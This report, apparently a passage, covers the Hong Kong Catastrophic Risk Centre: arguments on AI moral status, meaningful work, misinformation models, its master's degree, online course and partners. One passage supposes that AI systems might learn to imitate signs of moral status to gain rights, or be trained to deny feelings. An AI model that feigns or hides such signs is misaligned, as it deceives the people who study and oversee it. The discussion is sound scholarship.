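OpenMind could say that Emma's life is good for her overall and that the only alternative was not to create her. It might also give her a lot of pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would do this, since most people buy cheaper meat from animals that had worse lives. They also borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which you wrong a colleague by punching her in the nose even if you once helped her get a large pay rise. Giving pleasure to later versions of Emma also would not compensate the versions that OpenMind deleted.

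The example of the colleague is not quite parallel, because she would have existed anyway. A closer comparison is the philosopher Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. Most people would condemn them even if the child had a life worth living and would not otherwise have existed. This suggests that giving someone a good life overall does not excuse everything the creator does.

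Another defence is that a less scrupulous company would otherwise win the race. Bradley and Saad reply that this reasoning is self-fulfilling, because companies create the race they fear when they all act on it. This is true of the industry as a whole, but it doesn't settle what a single company should do if its rivals will race regardless. Bradley and Saad admit that the ethics of technological races are difficult. Their reply is more convincing as an argument for rules that bind every company.

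OpenMind might also try to make Emma want the life it has planned for her. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose deepest wish is to dive into the Sun and send back data. If Sun Probe gladly affirms its mission, it may seem that nobody has wronged it. But engineers cannot simply install Emma's values at the start. They would have to shape them through the same process that requires her consent. Her consent also would not be properly informed, because OpenMind has to deceive her. And if she ought to be free to reconsider her values, she might change her mind.

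Comparing OpenMind to parents only partly defends it. Parents also shape their children's values without consent, and nobody calls ordinary upbringing brainwashing. But good parents shape a child's values largely for the child's sake and hope the child will learn to think independently, whereas OpenMind gives Emma a strong aversion to examining her own values.

The most basic doubt is whether an AI system could be a moral patient at all, but Bradley and Saad's argument requires only a realistic chance that it could. They think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to assign a probability below 1% to an emulation like Emma having interests comparable to a human's. Even at 1%, ten million subjective years of testing would equal, in expectation, 100,000 years of human experience, or more than a thousand human lifetimes. People who distrust such calculations can still accept that an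 airline would need an extraordinary excuse for exposing passengers to a 1% chance of grave harm.

### Could people simply not build such systems?

Emulations may be decades away, so Bradley and Saad also apply the argument to Antony, an imaginary successor to today's language models who first runs in 2030. Antony has a robot body, learns continually from experience and has a "global workspace", a hub that shares information among the parts of his mind. Some scientists think this kind of sharing makes a mind conscious. Philosophers who think only living things can be conscious would disagree, but in a 2020 survey 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems, while 22% rejected or leaned against it. Even if Antony is not conscious, he might count morally because he has desires or acts as an agent.

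The obvious solution is not to create AI systems that might be moral patients. Bradley and Saad would welcome a worldwide moratorium on systems more advanced than today's best until there is an adequate plan for both alignment and ethical treatment. People could keep developing narrow tools in the meantime. But they fear that the chance to agree on a moratorium will not last, and that agreement may already be unrealistic. One reason is that a company that has paid to develop one such system can copy it cheaply and sell its labour many times over. Another is that some features that might make Antony conscious, such as the global workspace, could also make him more capable, so developers may build them without intending to create a moral patient.

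As more realistic measures, Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest that governments ban particularly risky designs, fund research on AI safety and consciousness, and give legal protection to AI systems that merit moral consideration. They also suggest taxing systems that show signs of being moral patients, and taxing uses that would mistreat these systems if they are moral patients. A government could combine the two taxes by multiplying a system's score for signs of moral status by its use's score for potential mistreatment. If the scores were 0.5 and 0.4, the company would pay 20% of the maximum rate. If either score were zero, it would pay nothing.

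A company could lower its bill under such a tax by hiding the signs, for example by training a system to deny having feelings without changing whatever might give rise to them. Bradley and Saad see a similar problem in Emma's case, where OpenMind has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself. Legal protection could create the opposite problem, because AI systems that are not moral patients might learn to imitate the signs to gain rights. All these policies therefore depend on better research into which signs indicate that a system is a moral patient.

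Misaligned AI could cause the kind of catastrophe that HKCRC studies. Mistreatment of AI systems, even on a vast scale, would not count as a catastrophe, because the centre's definition covers only harm to humans. If Emma is a moral patient, that may be a reason to widen the definition.

### Work, misinformation and weapons

O'Brien considers a future in which AI remains under control and does its job very well. *All Play and No Work?* (2025) is about work that people value for its own sake, such as science, philosophy and art. If a machine takes over a tedious job, the worker may need another income but can look for meaning elsewhere. O'Brien thinks the loss of meaningful work is harder to make up for.

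O'Brien argues that AI could reduce the incentives to do such work until humanity loses many of its skills. Even for people who kept doing the work, the existence of AI systems that could do it would undermine its meaning and value. For example, a researcher who spends ten years on a question may value the answer less if a machine could have produced it in an afternoon.

O'Brien's claim that an activity valuable for its own sake can lose value when something else does it better is most plausible for achievements like scientific discovery, because a scientist usually hopes to find something that people would otherwise not know. It is less plausible for chess, which does not need to produce anything beyond the game and which people still enjoy although computers beat them. It is also less plausible for a song written for a friend, where it matters who wrote it.

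Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, says a common response to such worries is that people can find the benefits of work elsewhere, often in better activities. The philosophers Bernard Suits and John Danaher defend a version in which people leave all work to machines and live in a "utopia of games". O'Brien rejects it and concludes that the threat to meaning is a reason to slow AI development. Other considerations could outweigh that reason, such as the lives that faster medical research might save.

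The "existential unemployment" in O'Brien's subtitle concerns the meaning of life, not extinction. It would still be a loss for people all over the world, and it might count as a loss of long-term potential if humanity permanently lost the ability to do science or philosophy for itself. Its milder forms are a serious social problem but not a catastrophe.

Yee's research concerns AI systems that institutions already use or may soon adopt. In *The limits of machine learning models of misinformation*, Yee (2025) argues that judgments about misinformation depend on the standards of the community making them, and that these standards change. A model trained on old judgments can therefore make mistakes even if it learned those judgments perfectly. In early 2020, for example, health officials in several countries advised the general public against wearing masks, but later recommended wearing them.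 A model trained on the earlier advice might have flagged the later advice as misinformation.

Yee considers three remedies. Larger fixed sets of training data would not solve the problem, because they would also go out of date. Influencing the public so that its standards fit the model would be unethical. Yee prefers to keep collecting new judgments, but thinks the resulting models would still be more like film recommendation systems than truth detectors. In *Machine learning, misinformation, and citizen science* (2023), Yee had already called for more democratic ways of assessing these models. The argument is most convincing where experts disagree or advice changes, and less convincing for fabricated quotations, because a community's opinion does not affect whether a quotation is fabricated.

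In a 2024 talk, *Machine Learning, Interpretability, & Drone Strikes*, Yee argued that the difficulty of understanding how military algorithms work is especially troubling in drone strikes, partly because of how governments define "terrorist". If the definition is vague, officers could know exactly which phone calls and journeys led an algorithm to pick someone out and still not know whether that person was a legitimate target.

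A mistaken strike can kill innocent people without threatening humanity, and a bad misinformation filter usually does less harm. Either could contribute to a larger disaster, for instance if a filter suppressed accurate warnings during a pandemic or automated weapons drew nuclear powers into a war. Yee's later project on automated weapons has "catastrophic risks" in its title, but the problems in the talk would be serious even if no strike led to a wider war.

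## Teaching, events and the centre's place in East Asia

The centre and the philosophy department jointly offer the Master of Arts in Artificial Intelligence and the Future (MAAIF), whose first students started in September 2024. Lingnan University's *Programme Highlight* introduces the degree with examples that include misinformation and automated weapons, both of which Yee researches.

### The master's degree

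According to Lingnan University's *About MAAIF*, technical AI degrees do not adequately prepare students for the ethical and philosophical questions that AI raises. MAAIF applicants need no technical background or strong mathematics. Students learn some coding and the basics of how AI systems work, but the programme focuses mainly on philosophy.

Full-time students normally finish the programme in one year and part-time students in two. Lingnan University's *Programme Curriculum* requires 30 credits, made up of four core courses and four electives worth three credits each, and a six-credit final project. Students choose the project's topic, and the university suggests showing the finished project to employers. The original core courses were Contemporary Issues in AI, Ethics of AI, Introduction to Automated Reasoning, and Minds & Machines, which covers whether people could build human or animal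 thought processes into machines.

Lingnan then made the core less technical. In the 2025–26 curriculum, listed in CTgoodjobs' *Master of Arts in Artificial Intelligence and the Future*, a course called Sci-fi, AI, and Reality replaces Automated Reasoning. Students who want formal training can still take Computability and Logic as an elective.

Catastrophic risk is a small part of the curriculum. The elective AI and Risk, worth 3 of the 30 credits, is the only course with "risk" in its title. Ethics of AI or Anticipating AI Futures may well cover the subject too, and a student could write a final project on it. Lingnan University's *MA in AI & the Future Programme Brochure* says graduates should be able to assess the risks of AI, and lists existential risks after fairness, bias and job displacement.

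The 2025–26 changes made AI and Risk harder to avoid. Students used to choose four electives from six, but now choose four from five, so anyone who skips AI and Risk has to take all four of the others.

MAAIF is better understood as a broad degree in the philosophy of AI than as training for work on catastrophic risk. The careers suggested in its brochure include art creator, compliance officer and start-up founder, but not AI safety researcher. The University of Hong Kong's undergraduate course *CCAI9003 Artificial Intelligence* covers catastrophic risk much more directly, introducing students to AI safety, including the potentially catastrophic risks of AI, alignment and governance.

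The full-time fee rose from HK$150,000 in 2024–25 to HK$170,000 (about US$22,000) in 2025–26. Studyportals' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future* still listed HK$170,000 in October 2026. Part-time students pay half the full-time fee each year for two years. Lingnan may waive the whole fee for outstanding students. At the 2025–26 rate, three full-time students paying the full fee would bring in HK$510,000, more than the basic salary Lingnan offered the centre's first postdoctoral fellow. Even a small class could therefore make a real difference to the department's budget, although some of the money must go on running the degree.

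### The free online course

The centre launched a free, bilingual online course, Ethics and Global Catastrophic Risks, in late February 2025. The course is much closer to the centre's original mission than the master's degree is. It has eight self-paced modules of text and video, with open-ended questions.

Asia Research News' *Lingnan University in Hong Kong offers free online self-learning course on AI* describes a course that starts with what risk is and how to make rational decisions under uncertainty. The course then turns to when it is acceptable to impose risks on other people. Drivers do this every day, for example, and most people think driving is permissible even though some drivers will kill someone. Later modules cover future generations, AI, environmental risks, the relation between science and risk, and how to govern catastrophic risks.

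The AI module covers present dangers from automated decision-making systems whose data or algorithms introduce bias, and future dangers from much more capable systems whose values might diverge from human ones. It also mentions technical work on making AI behaviour easier for designers to understand. Teaching the alignment problem within a wider course on risk is useful because many of the same questions arise for pandemics and nuclear war. For instance, students can compare a developer's decision to release a risky system with a laboratory's decision to study a dangerous virus.

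According to the university, the course had attracted more than 8,000 participants by May 2025, from mainland China, Hong Kong, South Asia, the United States and Europe. That suggests considerable interest in an academic subject, but the announcement does not define "participant", so the figure could include people who signed up and never watched a video. The figure also does not measure how many finished, what they learned or whether they changed their minds. Many free online courses lose most of their students before the end. If only 5% of the participants finished this one, that would be about 400 people, still far more than a typical philosophy seminar has.

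### Seminars and conferences

From its launch to June 2024, the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre listed 22 events, only two of which mention AI in their titles. One was a March 2022 talk by Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, on the role of universities in getting AI right. Other early speakers discussed nuclear war, geoengineering and how to design political institutions that govern well for the long term.

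The 2023–24 programme focused more on extinction and longtermism. Speakers included Jeff McMahan, on human extinction and the value of life, and Tim Mulgan, on what justice and meaning would look like for people facing imminent extinction. Mulgan's subject is close to Scheffler's infertility scenario.

Several guests discussed problems for longtermism. Valerie Soon's title, "What We Owe the Future is not Ours (Alone) to Give", plays on that of William MacAskill's 2022 book defending the view. Oscar Horta spoke on the neglect of possible futures that are bad overall. These futures matter a great deal to Fanciullo's debate because, if they are likely enough, preventing extinction could do more harm than good. Alan Hájek spoke on "cluelessness", the worry that we cannot foresee most of the long-term effects of our actions, which makes it hard to base decisions on them.

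PhilEvents' *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-day conference that the department organised at Lingnan on 5 and 6 December 2024, with speakers from universities in Hong Kong, Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and Canada. They were to discuss how to use AI fairly, what risks it poses and how to avoid them, and whether people should ever extend moral consideration to AI systems. Bradley and Saad's argument depends on the answer to the last question.

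### Kobe and Stockholm

The centre's first formal partner was Project Innovative Ethics at Kobe University in Japan. Sauchelli and the project's director, Naoto Chatani, signed an Agreement of Friendship and Cooperation on 5 December 2023. The centre said the agreement would let its fellows work with other research centres in Asia on the risks and morality of new technology. At a workshop after the signing, Takuya Niikawa of Kobe spoke alongside O'Brien and Yee, and the audience debated how people should treat animals and artificial agents.

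The Kobe group does much more practical work than HKCRC. It dates from 2007 and has carried out surveys on asbestos in an industrial city and on the aftermath of the 2011 earthquake, according to Kobe University's *Professor CHATANI Naoto* (2025). Chatani also leads a newer, university-wide project whose members look for ethical, legal and social problems while scientists are still developing a technology. Chatani warns that ethicists who work so closely with scientists may lose their critical attitude. HKCRC's philosophers run less risk of that but have fewer chances to change a technology before anyone uses it.

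The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, part of a research institute in Stockholm, became the third partner in June 2024, when the centre held a two-day workshop with it and the Kobe project. The Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre (2024) described the workshop as the beginning of a collaboration and reported ten talks by researchers in philosophy, computer science, psychology and political science.

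Kobe University's *HKCRC–Mimir–P.I.E. Workshop on Ethics, Technology, and the Future* (2024) lists nine of the talks. Anders Sandberg spoke on law and AI, Bradley on whether AI systems can be moral agents, and Song on imposing risks. Joe Roussos discussed longtermism and "unawareness", roughly the problem of planning for possibilities that nobody has thought of. Julia Mosquera discussed "accidental panspermia", the unintended spread of life beyond Earth, and what it would mean for animal populations. Other talks covered the privacy of smart glasses, climate change and democracy, the value of animal welfare, and epistocracy (rule by the knowledgeable). The range of topics was interesting but too wide to amount to a joint research programme.

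In August 2025, Kobe University described joint research with Lingnan as still to come. The two workshops are the clearest results of the agreement so far.

### Is it the first of its kind in Asia?

The Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre calls itself "the first of its kind in Asia", but whether that is true depends on how "its kind" is defined.

If "kind" means any university centre that studies disasters, the claim is false even within Hong Kong. Oxford and the Chinese University of Hong Kong set up a joint centre in 2011, and IRDR, an international disaster research programme, describes that centre's work as covering disaster risk and health resilience. If "kind" means any group that studies the ethics of new technology, Kobe's project has at least a serious competing claim, since it began work on applied ethics 15 years before HKCRC opened.

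The claim is plausible if it covers only research centres on global catastrophic and existential risks, which is how the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre described itself at its launch. The centre studies natural and human-made threats together and asks basic questions about why they matter, which neither of the two older bodies was set up to do. But it does not compare itself with earlier institutes in mainland China, Japan or Singapore, so it has not shown that the claim is true. Being first would also be weak evidence of importance, since a small centre can be the first of its kind and have little influence.

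### Other groups in Hong Kong

The AI & Humanity Lab at the University of Hong Kong is the closest to HKCRC in its methods. It is also rooted in philosophy, but it studies only AI. The philosopher Herman Cappelen directs it, and the lab's *People* page includes specialists in law and music. Simon Goldstein, one of its principal investigators, used to work at Lingnan and at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit that the lab lists as an affiliate.

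The centre and the AI & Humanity Lab overlap in subjects and people. In February 2025, Song and Bradley spoke at an event that the lab organised with two other groups. Song discussed moral disagreement and deep uncertainty as problems for an account of value alignment, and Bradley discussed the moral status of AI systems. In September 2025, the lab hosted a talk by Thorstad on instrumental convergence and power-seeking, and a week later held a symposium on *AI Welfare*, a forthcoming book by two Google researchers. Wang's paper and Bradley and Saad's paper address the same two subjects.

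The AI & Humanity Lab also has wider connections in East Asia. The programme committee for its *φ/PHAI Workshop Series* includes philosophers from Peking University, Fudan University, Hokkaido University in Japan and Yonsei University in South Korea. In January 2026 the lab held the first workshop of a project on AI consciousness with the Berggruen Institute in Beijing. HKCRC's distinctive strength is in questions that do not depend on AI, such as whether humanity's survival has value beyond the welfare of future people.

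The Chinese University of Hong Kong is stronger in law and computer science. CUHK LAW's *Legal Responses to the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a two-day conference the law faculty held in September 2025. Speakers from 13 jurisdictions considered international obligations, regulation based on levels of risk, and the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that governments should act against serious dangers before the evidence is conclusive. They asked what governments could do about the threat of extinction and largely took for granted that extinction would be bad, whereas Fanciullo and Sauchelli ask why it would be.

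A broader workshop followed at the same university on 1 and 2 December 2025. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Programme* lists technical talks, including one on manipulation and the safety of the most advanced models, and sessions on healthcare and on legal responses to existential risk from AI. Goldstein was on the existential risk panel. The named speakers and panellists came from five Hong Kong universities, none of them Lingnan. One programme is weak evidence, but it suggests that HKCRC was not automatically included when the city's AI researchers met to discuss safety.

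AI Safety Hong Kong, a volunteer group that started in April 2026, works to build up the AI safety field, mainly by attracting people and helping them start work in it. It calls itself the city's "first (and so far, only)" organisation dedicated to this purpose. This does not conflict with HKCRC's older claim, because HKCRC is a research centre and AI is only one of its subjects. In its first six months, the group held monthly webinars with about 50 live attendees and reading groups of 20 to 25 people. It had raised no money and was asking for between US$20,000 and US$85,000. It plans to run a five-week introductory course and a conference in 2027. The group might be useful to some MAAIF graduates who want to move from the philosophy of AI into safety work.

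Lingnan's School of Data Science also works on AI risk, and its events are easily confused with the centre's. In November 2024, ten days before the philosophers' conference, the school ran a workshop on generative AI with 12 speakers and more than 150 participants. Asia Research News' *Lingnan University in Hong Kong hosts international workshop* lists privacy, cybersecurity, bias, copyright and job losses among the risks discussed. The speakers included a computer scientist from Tsinghua University and a researcher from Microsoft. These are the school's contacts, so they do not show that the centre influences technical research.

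### Policy and technical research

Some of these groups have tried to reach governments directly. AI Safety Hong Kong responded to a Hong Kong government consultation on the city's five-year plan. The University of Hong Kong's Hong Kong Global AI Governance Hub reports a private meeting on 12 April 2026 at which policymakers, academics and industry leaders discussed AI safety and regulation across borders. Both activities put proposals before people who could change policy, but neither is proof that any policy changed.

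HKCRC has concentrated on academics, students and the public. In its announcements about the Kobe agreement, the 2024 workshop and the online course, it does not mention any government adopting its ideas or any technical team using its research. The computer scientists at the 2024 workshop may have learned from it, and an MAAIF graduate who becomes a compliance officer could one day affect how a company uses AI. Bradley and Saad's proposed taxes and Wang's idea of world model alignment are specific enough for policymakers and engineers to use, but their publication does not show that anyone has used them.
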